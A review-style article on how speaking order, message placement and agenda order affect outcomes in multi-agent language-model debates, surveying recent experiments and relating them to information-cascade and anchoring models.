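# Speaking order and position effects in multi-agent language-model conversations and debates

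## What "order" means when language models talk to each other

In multi-agent debate methods, several language models work on the same question by writing messages to one another. Each participant, called an *agent*, has its own instructions and may be a different model or a copy of the same one. An agent gives an answer, reads the others' answers, and may then revise its own. The group's final answer often comes from a vote, though some systems average the agents' scores or leave the decision to a separate judge model. The agents usually write in sequence, and that sequence can affect which answer wins. But "order" can refer to the sequence of at least four different things in a debate, and an experiment on one may provide no evidence about another.

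### A transcript that grows

A language model answers from the text in its context, which a program supplies with each request. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, describes the interface as stateless, meaning that the program sends the full conversation history every time. In a beta feature, Anthropic's servers store the conversation for a short time, so the program sends only the new messages. The program can also insert text that Claude never wrote and label it as one of Claude's earlier turns.

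In a conversation between language models, a program prompts one agent for a message, adds the message to a transcript, and passes the transcript to the next agent. "Speaking" means producing a message, and "reading" means having it in the context. Because the program controls the transcript, an experimenter can move or replace a message without telling the agents.

Take three agents, A, B and C, and two rounds, where a *round* is one pass in which every agent speaks once. Write A1 for A's message in round one, and so on. In *sequential debate* each agent sees the messages already written in the current round. In *simultaneous debate* the agents write without seeing the current round's messages and read them afterwards. All of them have the question. Beyond that, this is what each agent has in front of it, its own earlier messages included:

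| Message about to be written | Already read in sequential debate | Already read in simultaneous debate |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | nothing | nothing |
| B1 | A1 | nothing |
| C1 | A1, B1 | nothing |
| A2 | A1, B1, C1 | A1, B1, C1 |
| B2 | A1, B1, C1, A2 | A1, B1, C1 |
| C2 | A1, B1, C1, A2, B2 | A1, B1, C1 |

With *n* agents, the agent in place *k* of round *r* has (*r* − 1)*n* + (*k* − 1) messages before it in sequential debate and (*r* − 1)*n* in simultaneous debate. Simultaneous debate has no speaking order in the sense that the number of earlier messages does not depend on *k*.

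The two columns differ most in round one, where simultaneous debate begins with three independent answers and sequential debate with one. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, ran sequential debates of three agents over four rounds, so only the first of the twelve messages in each debate was independent of the others. After round one the sequential scheme is more even, because each agent responds to the latest message from both of the others. A2 follows B1 and C1, B2 follows C1 and A2, and C2 follows A2 and B2. Two asymmetries remain. B1 and C1 were written after A1, and no agent answers C2. If the group votes on its last-round answers, C will have seen both of the other agents' final answers before giving its own, while A will have seen neither.

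*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) uses both columns of the table, under the names "round-robin" and "synchronous", and ends a debate as soon as the models agree or after four rounds. Agreement after one synchronous round is agreement between independent verdicts, whereas in a round-robin the second model has read the first model's verdict before giving its own. In *L-MAD* (2026), a study of debate on legal questions, the agents see only the two most recent turns, so the opening message soon drops out of view, though replies to it may still carry some of its content.

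### Four kinds of order

*Speaking order* is the sequence in which agents write their messages. It determines what each agent has read before it writes, so changing the order changes the messages themselves. If B opens instead of A, B's first message will probably be different because B has nothing to respond to, and that difference affects every later message.

*Message placement* is the position of an already written message in the text that a model reads. Changing it moves the message without changing its wording. Simultaneous debate removes speaking order but not message placement, because in round two each agent still reads the other agents' messages in a sequence that a program has to choose.

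Xu and colleagues make the same distinction, separating the order of information inside a fixed input from a speaking order that changes the history of the interaction. Researchers sometimes blur this distinction in their wording. In *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used simultaneous debate, in which agents answered independently and the experimenters then varied where correct and incorrect answers appeared in the text that every agent read next. The paper describes its result as one about agents "speaking later", although only the position of their messages in the text varied. Xu and colleagues report an advantage for the agent that speaks first, while Zhang and colleagues report an advantage for messages placed last. These results do not contradict each other, because the first concerns speaking order and the second concerns position in the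 input.

*Presentation order* is the sequence in which a judge sees the two sides of a debate. When the judge is a language model, this is a special case of message placement, with its own name because the reader is outside the debate and decides its outcome. Presentation order can differ from speaking order. If two debaters write their opening statements simultaneously, neither speaks first, but one statement still has to be placed first. Swapping the two sides is messier when the second debater was replying to the first, because the judge would read the reply before the argument it answers.

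*Agenda order* is the sequence in which questions or sub-questions are discussed, regardless of who speaks. A committee can discuss the budget before or after the hiring plan, with the same people speaking in the same order either way.

### Hard cases

Whether agents speak simultaneously depends on what each had in its context when it wrote, regardless of when the computer ran the request. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), two agents play a repeated game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the condition with communication, each sends the other a one-sentence, non-binding message before each move. The program calls the agents one after another, but it holds the first message in a buffer until the second exists, then reveals both before either agent acts. Each agent writes its message from the history up to the previous round, so neither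 can tailor its message to the other's. By the definitions above, this is a simultaneous protocol.

Conversely, an experiment can have "order" in its label without testing speaking order. One example is in Wu, Li and Li (2025), *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, where teams of agents solve Knight-Knave-Spy puzzles. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and spies may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from the characters' statements. Each agent first proposes a complete solution. The agents then discuss one character at a time, taking turns to argue about that character's role and revising their solutions before moving on to the next.

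One of the six factors in this study is "debate order", which here means agenda order, the order in which the agents discuss the puzzle's characters. (The paper calls the characters "players", so they are easy to mistake for the debaters.) This order could matter because an early conclusion constrains later ones. In one example puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, so a team that has decided Violet is a knight must also accept that Rachel is honest. To test the factor, Wu and colleagues let the agents agree on an order instead of using the default fixed one.

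The effect was small. In a regression on 745 observations, the indicator labelled "debate order same" had a coefficient of 0.035 (standard error 0.019) for the share of characters the team identified correctly, and 0.002 (standard error 0.017) for how much the agents agreed over the course of the debate. Neither is statistically significant, but the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about −0.2 to +7.2 percentage points. If the indicator marks the fixed order, as its label suggests, the data are compatible with no difference and also with a useful advantage for the fixed order over the order the agents chose. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a different sequence from the effect of being free to choose it.

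The abstract of Wu and colleagues sums this up by listing order among the structural parameters that "offer limited gains". That is hardly evidence about whether it matters who speaks first, because the manipulation did not change the sequence of debaters. Even if it had, the set-up would have muted any first-speaker advantage, because every agent commits to a full solution before the discussion starts, and the debate prompt then shows each debater all the agents' current positions. The first agent to argue about Violet therefore already knows what the others think.

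In some systems, the speaking order is not set in advance but results from the conversation itself. *Shaping Opinion* (2026) describes a simulator that scores the agents after each utterance and lets the highest-scoring agent speak next, unless someone explicitly addresses an agent, which overrides the scores. If the early speakers in such transcripts turned out to be the influential ones, the reason might be their position or whatever earned them a high score.

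*Beyond Frameworks* (2025) lists four interaction patterns. Three fit the table above: agents talk simultaneously, one by one in a fixed sequence, or one by one in a random sequence. In the remaining pattern, which is looser still, each agent decides whom to address. There is then no common transcript, and two agents that write one after another may have read quite different things, so one has to check the messages an agent received to know what it was responding to.

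### Protocols in use

An early and influential comparison of protocols comes from Chan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ChatEval*, who built a team of language-model referees to grade text. They tried three ways of handling the chat history:

- In *one-by-one* talk the referees take turns in a set order, and each one's context contains what previous speakers have said. This is sequential debate.
- In *simultaneous talk* the referees respond without seeing the current round's messages, in order "to nullify the impact of the speaking order".
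- *Simultaneous talk with a summarizer* adds a further model, which condenses each round's messages; the referees receive the summary in place of the messages.

Simultaneous talk removes speaking order, but its pseudocode still puts the messages in a fixed order. The program goes through the referees from first to last, puts each response into a buffer, and appends the same buffer to everyone's history. Every referee therefore reads the messages in the same sequence every round, with the last referee's message always at the end, so message placement is constant but not necessarily neutral.

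A summarizer removes that regularity, since the referees no longer see the separate messages, but it introduces another. *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey of communication between agents, notes that a summarizing agent reintroduces some sequential dependency. The other agents now wait for and rely on one model's account of the round, so they all receive the same ordering and the same omissions.

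With three referees, two rounds and the ChatGPT model of the time, one-by-one talk matched human judgments on 60% of questions, against 55% for each simultaneous variant and 53.8% for a single model working alone. The benchmark has 80 questions, so the five-point gap is four questions, far too few to rank the protocols. Models have also changed a great deal since 2023. Even with more questions, the comparison would not isolate an effect of speaking order, because it tests whether taking turns matters, not whether the grade changes when a different referee speaks first.

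ChatEval also shows why a protocol's name is not quite enough to establish what each agent sees. Taken literally, the paper's pseudocode for one-by-one talk adds each message only to the histories of the speaker and the agents who come after it, so the first referee would start round two without the others' messages. Yet in the paper's sample debate, the first referee, Alice, begins a second turn by thanking both of the others for their points. The pseudocode and the program evidently differ somewhere, and only the prompts the agents received can settle what they had read.

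Simultaneous and sequential designs both remain common. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) classified 151 debate designs from 141 papers, using searches that ended in July 2025. They found that 47.0% were simultaneous, 42.4% were sequential and 8.0% were hybrids, which alternate between phases of independent work and phases in which agents build on each other's work. The growing transcript is also the norm, with agents receiving each other's messages word for word in 86.1% of the designs and as summaries in 10.6%. Motger and colleagues note that researchers rarely control agent order as an experimental variable. Many published results on sequential debate therefore don't separate the effect of order from the effects of other factors.

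### Primacy, recency, conformity and role

Three terms recur in this literature. *Primacy* means giving more weight to what comes first, and *recency* means giving more weight to what comes last. For the agent about to write C1 in the table, primacy would favour A1 and recency would favour B1. *Conformity* means changing an answer towards the one peers have stated.

An agent can benefit from speaking first even without primacy, the tendency to give earlier messages more weight. Suppose A speaks first, and B and C adopt its answer in round one. By round two, a reader that weights every message equally will have seen A's answer three times, and that answer will win the vote because it appears most often. The advantage comes from conformity, which A could start because it spoke first.

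Conformity is hard to observe because it requires knowing what the agent would have answered alone, and sequential debate shows this only for the opening speaker. Xu and colleagues therefore questioned every model separately and used these answers as the reference point. Conformity is also narrower than "majority pressure". In the puzzle experiments of Wu and colleagues, one weak model that began a discussion as part of a mistaken majority ended it with the right answer in only 3.6% of cases, compared with 30.0% and 34.4% for two stronger models. The weak model may have been deferring to the group, but keeping its original answer does not count as conformity as defined here.

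Finally, an agent's position is distinct from its role. Its position is its place in the sequence, and its role is the job its instructions give it. Many systems tie each role to a fixed position. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this can mean that a critic always speaks after an advisor, or a programmer after a product manager. If the group in such a system mostly ends up agreeing with the critic, the instruction to look for faults may produce better arguments, or the group might have agreed with anyone who spoke last. Testing these explanations requires changing the order, for example by having the critic speak first, rather than running more debates in the same sequence.

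## The advantage of speaking first

One way to test whether speaking order matters is to change only an agent's position and see whether the group's decision changes. Xu and colleagues did this with teams of unequal ability, and the strong model won far more of its disagreements when it opened the debate than when it spoke last. In most other experiments, opening also helped, but the size of the advantage, the models it appeared in, and whether it lasted to the end of the debate varied.

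### A strong model before or after two weak ones

Each team had two copies of a weak model and one copy of a stronger model, meaning one that scored higher when it answered the questions alone. Five models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral served as the weak model, and each was paired with both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, which gives ten pairings.

The teams answered 798 multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (many academic subjects), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems). They debated sequentially for four rounds, and the majority answer in the last round became the team's answer. Every team debated every question twice, once in the order strong-weak-weak and once weak-weak-strong.

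The influence measure starts from the answers that the models gave alone. Call the strong model's standalone answer *s*, the weak model's standalone answer *w*, and the group's final answer *f*. Then

strong-agent influence = (questions where *s* ≠ *w* and *f* = *s*) ÷ (questions where *s* ≠ *w* and *f* is either *s* or *w*)

The measure excludes questions on which the two models agreed from the start and debates that ended on an answer neither had given. About 45% of questions remain. Weak-agent influence is 100% minus this measure.

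| Benchmark | Influence of strong agent, speaking last | Influence of strong agent, speaking first | Group accuracy, strong agent last | Group accuracy, strong agent first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 63.15% | 82.21% | 73.90% | 75.00% |
| GPQA Diamond | 53.63% | 74.75% | 58.59% | 60.71% |
| SuperGPQA | 45.23% | 81.06% | 49.30% | 53.95% |
| AQuA-RAT | 73.32% | 81.35% | 83.95% | 85.45% |
| Average | 58.83% | 79.84% | 66.43% | 68.78% |

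Speaking first raised the strong agent's influence by an average of 21 percentage points. Its influence rose in all 40 combinations of team and benchmark, by between 0.1 and 58.5 points. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.3 points, with increases in 30 combinations, decreases in eight and no change in two. Both average increases are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Even when it spoke last, the strong agent won most of its disagreements, despite being outnumbered two to one. If no agent had ever changed its answer, the weak side would have won every vote, and strong-agent influence would have been zero in both orders. Speaking first gives an agent better odds, but ability mattered more here. The weak side prevailed in 41% of disagreements when it spoke first and 20% when it didn't.

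The large shift in influence produced only a small gain in accuracy. A shift of 21 points on 45% of the questions means that roughly one question in ten switched to the strong model's answer. The resulting gain of 2.3 points implies that, on those questions, the strong model's answer was right only about 25 percentage points more often than the weak model's. The strong model working alone scored 62.32%, less than the group scored in either order, so the weak agents contributed something useful even though they also led the group to some wrong answers.

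The order effect was smaller when the models were further apart in ability. Xu and colleagues define the capability gap as the strong model's standalone accuracy minus the weak model's, which averaged 21 points. In their regression, each extra point of gap took about 0.39 points off the influence gained by opening:

gain in influence from opening ≈ 21.0 − 0.385 × (gap − 21.0)

That predicts a gain of about 25 points for models 10 points apart and about 14 points for models 40 points apart. The two extreme pairings show the same pattern. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are 8 points apart, the stronger model's influence, averaged over the benchmarks, rose from 36% to 73% when it opened. With GPT-4o mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which are 36 points apart, it rose from 80% to 92%.

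Part of this could be a ceiling effect, since an agent that already wins 80% of its disagreements can gain only 20 percentage points. The difference remains but is smaller when measured in odds, which are a fairer comparison. Speaking first multiplied the strong agent's odds of prevailing by about 4.7 in the close pairing and 2.9 in the distant one. Xu and colleagues found no sign that the accuracy gain depended on the gap (p = 0.50).

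### What else changes when the strong agent moves

Xu and colleagues call their result a first-speaker bias. The numbers are clear, but the study's design allows other interpretations. The points that follow are inferences from that design, not findings of the paper.

Moving the strong agent from first to last also changes how many opponents' answers it reads before it responds. When it speaks first, it reads none. When it speaks last, it reads two, and these will often agree because the weak agents are copies of one model and the second has read the first's answer. If the strong agent then adopts their shared answer, it may be deferring to a majority, and might do so wherever the majority appeared in the sequence. When the strong agent speaks first, the first weak agent reads only one opposing answer. If it adopts that answer, the second weak agent is outnumbered two to one, so changing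 the speaking order also changes which agent faces a majority.

Testing the order weak-strong-weak would help separate the effect of speaking first from the effect of the number of opposing answers the strong agent reads before speaking. Xu and colleagues did not run it because they deliberately kept the weak agents adjacent, so that the second always replied directly to the first. In this order, the strong agent would read one opposing answer before speaking. Its influence should stay near 59% if only speaking first matters, but should be somewhere between 59% and 80% if the number of opposing answers matters.

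The measure also scores the debate against standalone answers, so it can count an answer as losing when an agent that spoke after the opener dropped it before anyone saw it.

Xu and colleagues give the example of an engineering question about what determines the standard dimensions of a key, the part that transmits torque between a shaft and a hub. Asked alone, the weak model chose the key's thickness, and the strong model chose the shaft's diameter, which is correct. In a debate where two weak agents spoke before the strong one, the strong agent endorsed key thickness in its first message, and all three agents kept that answer to the end. Nobody proposed the correct answer, so the weak agents never had a chance to accept or reject it. When a personality prompt told the strong agent to resist others' views, it still spoke last but gave its own answer, and both weak agents adopted it in the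 next round.

This is one trace, picked as an illustration, but it shows how the whole effect could arise even if later messages were just as persuasive. Suppose that an answer nobody states never wins. An agent's influence is then the chance that it states its answer multiplied by the chance that a stated answer prevails. A strong agent that speaks first almost always states its answer, so that answer must prevail about 80% of the time. If a stated answer did equally well from the last position, an influence of 59% would mean that the strong agent stated its answer in 74% of disagreements (0.59 ÷ 0.80). Silently giving up its answer about a quarter of the time would therefore be enough to account for the 21 points.

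I don't want to lean too hard on one assumption, and the true split may be different.

 Xu and colleagues recorded every agent's answer in every round, so their data could settle the matter.

### Two agents and no majority

A debate between two agents avoids the majority problem, because the second speaker has read only one opponent. Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold (2026) ran several thousand such debates in *Beyond Inefficiency*, mainly to study how rudeness affects an argument. Two copies of the same model took opposite sides on a question, such as whether to ban gambling or lower the voting age, and each tried to convince the other. In most debates, one agent had instructions to be unpleasant.

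The agent that started the discussion won more than half the time with all three models:

| Model | Opener's win rate when arguing for | Opener's win rate when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (405 billion parameters) | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion) | 66.3% | 66.4% |
| Mistral Small (24 billion) | 57.8% | 62.3% |

Both debaters are the same model, so a difference in ability can't explain the advantage of speaking first. Topics that happen to favour one side can't explain it either, because they would help openers arguing that side and hurt openers arguing the other.

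Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold never define a win. For the procedure, they refer readers to an earlier paper, *The High Cost of Incivility* (Mangold, 2025), in which a debate ends when an agent replies with the word "convinced" or when a separate moderator model finds that the two agree. An agent presumably loses by declaring itself convinced, but the prompt has the moderator report only whether the agents agree and why, not which side they agree on. For GPT-OSS, the win rates of the two sides add up to 100% at every level of rudeness, so every debate apparently had a winner, including any that the moderator ended. Neither paper gives the rule for choosing that winner.

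"Starting" is also ambiguous. In Mangold's procedure, both agents give an opening statement, and the program then randomly picks which agent begins each exchange. The starter could be the agent that gave the first opening statement or the one that began the first exchange. Either way, its opponent would often begin later exchanges, so the advantage would have to persist through those exchanges.

The reported p-values, all below 0.0001, are probably too small. They come from binomial tests, which treat each debate as an independent trial, but there were only 64 topics. The 4,000 Mistral debates average about 60 per topic, and the two newer models reused the debaters from the earlier study. Treating all debates on a topic as copies of one another is a harsh correction that leaves 64 observations and a standard error of 6.25 percentage points. The Llama and GPT-OSS rates would still be 2.6 to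 3.0 standard errors above 50%, but Mistral's 57.8% would be only 1.2 above, which is compatible with chance. The real overlap between debates is surely smaller than this, so the advantage looks solid for two of the models and likely for the third, although there is more doubt about what "winning" means.

### Some models follow and others don't

Speaking first can help an agent only if the next agent defers to it, and models differ greatly in how readily they defer. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, pairs of models debated who was to blame in 1,000 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum. Each pair debated sequentially in both speaking orders.

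When Claude 3.7 Sonnet spoke first and GPT-4.1 second, nearly 90% of debates ended in agreement after one round, compared with only 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. The two models agreed on 66% of dilemmas when they answered independently. GPT-4.1 therefore moved towards Claude's verdict after reading it, while Claude, if anything, moved away from GPT-4.1's, so speaking first apparently helped only Claude.

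A statistical model fitted to all the debates gives similar results. Each peer that had already given a verdict in the current round multiplied GPT-4.1's odds of giving the same verdict by 9.2. The multiplier was 5.2 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 1.03, or practically no effect, for Claude. In separate debates, each such peer halved the odds for DeepSeek-V3.2, so an agent that speaks first against DeepSeek might be at a disadvantage.

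In simultaneous debates, where GPT-4.1 gave its first verdict independently, it changed that verdict in only 0.6% to 3.1% of dilemmas. It followed other agents readily only when it had not yet given a verdict of its own. This fits the idea that the first speaker gains by reaching the other agents before they have stated an answer, though these are older models and each debate ran only once.

The second speaker can matter as much as the first. In three-way debates, GPT-4.1 steered more than 70% of dilemmas towards "not to blame" when it spoke first and Claude spoke last, but the effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. A single agent that doesn't follow the first speaker may be enough to keep later speakers from following, at least if it speaks early.

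### Smaller effects and a null result

Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, used a newer model, GPT-5.5 Chat, in panels that judged whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. A skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert spoke in all six possible orders, so no role was tied to a position. The best order was more accurate than the worst by 1.6 to 8.0 percentage points, depending on the dataset. Panels leaned towards "not supported" when the skeptic spoke first and towards "supported" when the advocate did.

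A model's output varies from run to run, so accuracy would differ between the best and worst of six speaking orders even if order had no effect. Changing the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, moved accuracy by up to two points on two of the datasets. The gaps between the best and worst orders on three datasets, 1.6 to 2.4 points, are about that size, but the 8.0-point gap on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, is much larger.

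The agents on Ji's panel answered independently in round one and saw one another's arguments only in round two, so none could influence another's first verdict. The six speaking orders, as Ji calls them, may have changed only the sequence in which the round-two prompt listed the arguments, in which case the result is about message placement.

Ban, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Completing Missing Annotation*, report no order effect. Two copies of Llama 3.3 debated whether a passage was relevant to a search query, and swapping which agent started from "relevant" and which from "not relevant" made no difference. This is to be expected, because both agents saw both positions from the beginning, and each then read only the previous round's messages. Neither agent spoke before the other, so the result does not conflict with a first-speaker advantage in sequential debate.

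Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold cite a 2025 study of simulated price negotiations by Takenami and colleagues, which found that the first offer pulled the outcome towards it and that reasoning models were less susceptible. This effect comes from the offer's content and may not benefit whoever speaks first. For example, a seller who opens with too low a price would pull the final price down.

### An early shift that mostly disappears

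The experiments so far measure how debates end. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) also tracked opinions during the debates. A Republican, a Democrat and a neutral agent, all running on Llama 3.2, discussed abortion, climate change, gun violence and illegal immigration. Each debate had opening statements, ten rounds and closing statements. A separate model, Mistral 7B, rated how strongly each statement agreed with a given proposition on a scale from 1 to 7.

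Bandaru and colleagues ran all six speaking orders. Order had a significant effect on average attitudes for abortion (p = 0.00017), climate change (p = 0.000035) and gun violence (p = 0.010), and they list no such result for immigration. The effect appeared mainly in the opening statements and first rounds, where all the agents leaned further right if the Republican had spoken first and further left if the Democrat had. By the closing remarks, attitudes tended to be the same regardless of who had spoken first.

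They give no effect sizes, so it is hard to know how large the early shift was on the seven-point scale. The p-values also concern attitudes averaged over the debate. The difference appeared to fade, but they report no test of this, so a small difference could have remained unnoticed.

The closing statement may itself have helped to wipe out the difference. In another experiment, Bandaru and colleagues compared debates with an announced closing statement to debates that finished on an ordinary round. They calculated a reversion ratio:

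*R* = (average of middle rounds − final attitude) ÷ (average of middle rounds − opening attitude)

A ratio of 1 means the agent finished where it had started, 0 means it stayed at its mid-debate average, and a negative value means it moved further from its starting point. The Republican agent's average ratio was −0.03 when the ending was not announced and −2.18 when it was, though the exact size means little because the ratio becomes erratic when an agent has barely moved by mid-debate. The neutral agent's ratio rose from 0.31 to 0.43 with the announcement, and the Democrat's hardly changed. If an announced ending pushes agents towards a default position, it will bring their attitudes together regardless of speaking order, and the opener's effect will seem to fade on its own.

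### Why some effects last

The studies that followed sequential debates to the end differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Do agents have an assigned side? | When does the debate end? | Effect of opening at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | No | After four rounds | Influence 21 points higher |
| Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold | Yes | When one agent is convinced or both agree | Opener wins 58% to 69% |
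| *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* | No | At consensus, or after four rounds | Depends on which model follows |
| Bandaru and colleagues | Yes | After ten rounds and closing statements | Mostly gone |

One difference is the stopping rule, since an early lead can't fade if the debate ends first. The moral debates stopped as soon as the models agreed, so if the second model adopted the first one's verdict, no later round could undo it. A concession was also final in the debates of Moldovan-Mauer and Mangold.

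Xu and colleagues always ran their debates for four rounds, so the stopping rule doesn't explain their result. The likely reason is that the losing answer dropped out of the conversation. Their agents had no side to defend, and once all three had written the same answer, they had no instructions that would lead them to bring back another. In a pilot with 50 questions, unanimous agreement rose steeply in the first few rounds and levelled off by the fourth, and further rounds added little accuracy. Running the debates for longer would probably not have removed the opener's advantage.

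In the political debates, by contrast, the Republican and Democrat agents had instructions to win over the neutral agent and kept their political identities throughout. The side that didn't open still argued its case in every round. An early lead may therefore last when the agents can settle on one answer and stop arguing for the others, and fade when their instructions keep them disagreeing.

This is a guess based on four studies that also differed in their models, tasks and measures, but it would be easy to test. One could rerun the political debates and stop half of them at the first sign of agreement, or rerun the question-answering debates with one agent told to keep defending the answer it gave on its own. Both tests should compare speaking orders in the last ordinary round, before any announcement that the debate is about to end.

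## How early answers produce conformity

Economists and philosophers modelled how early answers influence later ones before anyone staged debates between language models. In an *information cascade*, the answers already given outweigh an agent's own evidence, so the agent has good reason to ignore that evidence and copy. In *anchoring*, every agent blends its own view with what it has heard, and the earliest view enters the blend most often. Either could explain the first-speaker advantage that Xu and colleagues measured, but they imply different levels of influence for the second and last speakers and different limits on how confident a group can become.

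### Cascades: when copying is rational

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch's *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* and Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* both presented the idea in 1992. In a simple version, agents choose one after another between two answers. Each agent has a private piece of evidence, called a signal, that points to the right answer 70% of the time. Agents see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. When the evidence for the two answers is equal, an agent follows its own signal.

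The first agent has only its own signal, so it follows it. The second agent also follows its own signal, even when that signal contradicts the first agent's choice, because the two then cancel out and it breaks the tie in favor of its own. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals. If they match, the third agent has two signals on one side and at most one on the other, so it copies them whatever its own signal is. The fourth agent knows that the third would have copied in any case, so it also has two signals against at most one, and copies. The same is true of every later agent. If the first two choices differ, they cancel out, and the third agent is in the same position as the first.

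Each fresh pair is right with probability 0.7² = 0.49, wrong with probability 0.3² = 0.09, and split with probability 0.42. Splits only postpone the outcome, so

chance of locking onto the wrong answer = 0.09 ÷ (0.49 + 0.09) = 0.09 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 15.5%

*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) calls this kind of lock-in on the worse option a "pessimism trap". Eleven agents who answered independently and then voted would be wrong only about 7.8% of the time, and five would be wrong 16.3% of the time. A sequence of a thousand agents therefore does barely better than a vote among five, because the evidence held by the other 995 or so never reaches the group.

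In this version the first speaker has no advantage over the second, because both agents act on their own evidence. A wrong signal in either position leads the group to the wrong answer in 41% of cases, and a right signal does so in 5%. This result depends on what agents do in a tie. Here, as in *Observational Learning with a Budget* (2025), they follow their own signal, but Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch let them choose at random. With random choice, the second agent sometimes copies the first, and the error rate rises to 24.7%. A wrong first signal then misleads the group 74% of the time, compared with 39% for a wrong second signal. The first speaker's advantage therefore depends heavily on how an agent responds to a single peer who disagrees with it.

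A cascade also looks better supported than it is. After two matching choices, an answer is 84.5% likely to be right, and that probability stays the same however many agents join in, because their choices add no new evidence.

Debates between language models differ from this setup in two ways. Agents usually write out their reasons, so a later agent can check the evidence instead of inferring it from a bare choice. Also, copies of one model reading the same question don't have independent signals. They tend to make the same mistakes, so the vote of eleven would be less accurate than the calculation suggests.

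That second difference makes cascades hard to spot. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that in chains of models with 70 billion or more parameters, agreement exceeded 99.9% and error correction stayed below 0.1%. It attributes this to agents passing the first agent's decision down the chain unchanged. That may be right, but copies of one model might have agreed nearly as often without reading each other's answers. A better test is the paper's own criterion, that a cascade is present when earlier agents' positions predict the final decision better than the evidence in the case does.

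### Anchoring: when everyone averages

Suppose instead that three agents estimate a number. The first states its own view. Each later speaker puts half its weight on its own view and half on the mean of the earlier statements. The statements then contain the three original views in these proportions:

| | First agent's view | Second agent's view | Third agent's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 100% | 0% | 0% |
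| Second statement | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Third statement | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| Average of the statements | 62.5% | 20.8% | 16.7% |

If the agents privately think 80, 50 and 20, they say 80, 65 and 46.25. The average of the statements is 63.75, above the 50 that an average of the private views would give, so a system that averages its agents' scores favours the first speaker. The last statement is below 50, so a system that lets the last agent report the outcome favours the last speaker. The middle speaker has little influence under either rule.

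More rounds can remove this ambiguity. *Anchoring in Deliberations* (Hartmann and Rafiee Rad, 2018) models groups in which each member states a number in turn and everyone else updates immediately. Members who regard each other as equally reliable move halfway towards the speaker. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad prove that such a group converges on a single number, and that the earlier a member speaks, the more weight their initial view has in that number.

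The weights themselves follow from the updating rule. In a group of *n*, the initial view of speaker *i* makes up

2^(*n* − *i*) ÷ (2^*n* − 1)

of the consensus. With three members that is 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Every speaker counts for twice as much as the next, and the first counts for more than half however large the group is. Since everybody ends on the same number, it doesn't matter whose last statement one reads.

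In simulations where group members differed in reliability and had to estimate one another's reliability, the first speaker still had an advantage, even in some groups where everyone else was more reliable. A member with a reliability of 0.85 had much less influence when speaking in the middle or at the end of the sequence than at the start.

Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, found a similar pattern when groups of 3 to 99 simulated agents discussed rankings of three options. They measured how far the group's final ranking lay from each agent's original one, as a share of the maximum distance. Speaking first cut that distance by 21.7 percentage points on average, while having the most social influence cut it by only 2.4. In groups of 51, the advantage over the last speaker was 10.5 points for the second speaker, 4.8 for the third and 1.5 for the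 fourth, with no advantage after that. Influence mattered more than order only in very small groups. In groups of three, the most influential agent had the original ranking closest to the outcome (ties included) in 63.6% of runs, compared with 54% for the first speaker.

They argue that the opening statement is the only view anyone hears that another speaker hasn't already influenced. The second speaker has already moved towards the first by the time it speaks, the third has moved twice, and so on. They conclude that anchoring is a structural bias, which can arise even among fully rational agents.

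Calling the agents "fully rational" seems too generous. They are rational in that they move no further than they need to, given how much weight they put on the speaker, but they treat each statement as if it were entirely new information. In the three-agent example, a listener who knew the rule could work out the second speaker's private view by doubling its statement and subtracting the first (2 × 65 − 80 = 50). If every agent did this, the first speaker would have no extra weight. Agents in a cascade make the corresponding correction by ignoring choices they know were copies. Anchoring requires agents to count the first view again each time someone repeats it, a mistake that language models may well make.

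The size of the effect also depends on how readily agents change their views. When Rafiee Rad and colleagues required agents to give their own views at least as much weight as the speaker's, the benefit of going first fell from 21.7 points to 4.7.

### Beliefs that leave the range

One testable consequence of averaging is that the result always lies between the lowest and highest starting numbers. If three agents start out 50%, 60% and 70% sure of a diagnosis, no amount of averaging can make any of them 90% sure.

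Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, found that language models often break this limit. Three copies of a model read a list of symptoms and gave probabilities for the five diseases they considered most likely out of 42. Over five further rounds, each agent saw its own previous answer and that of one neighbour. Across 30 runs per model, at least one agent's probability for the correct disease moved more than 0.10 outside the group's initial range in 77% of runs with Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), 27% with gpt-oss-20b and 23% with Qwen3-32B. In one Llama run, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's initial estimate.

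Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden anchor, an internal belief that keeps pulling on an agent whatever its neighbours say:

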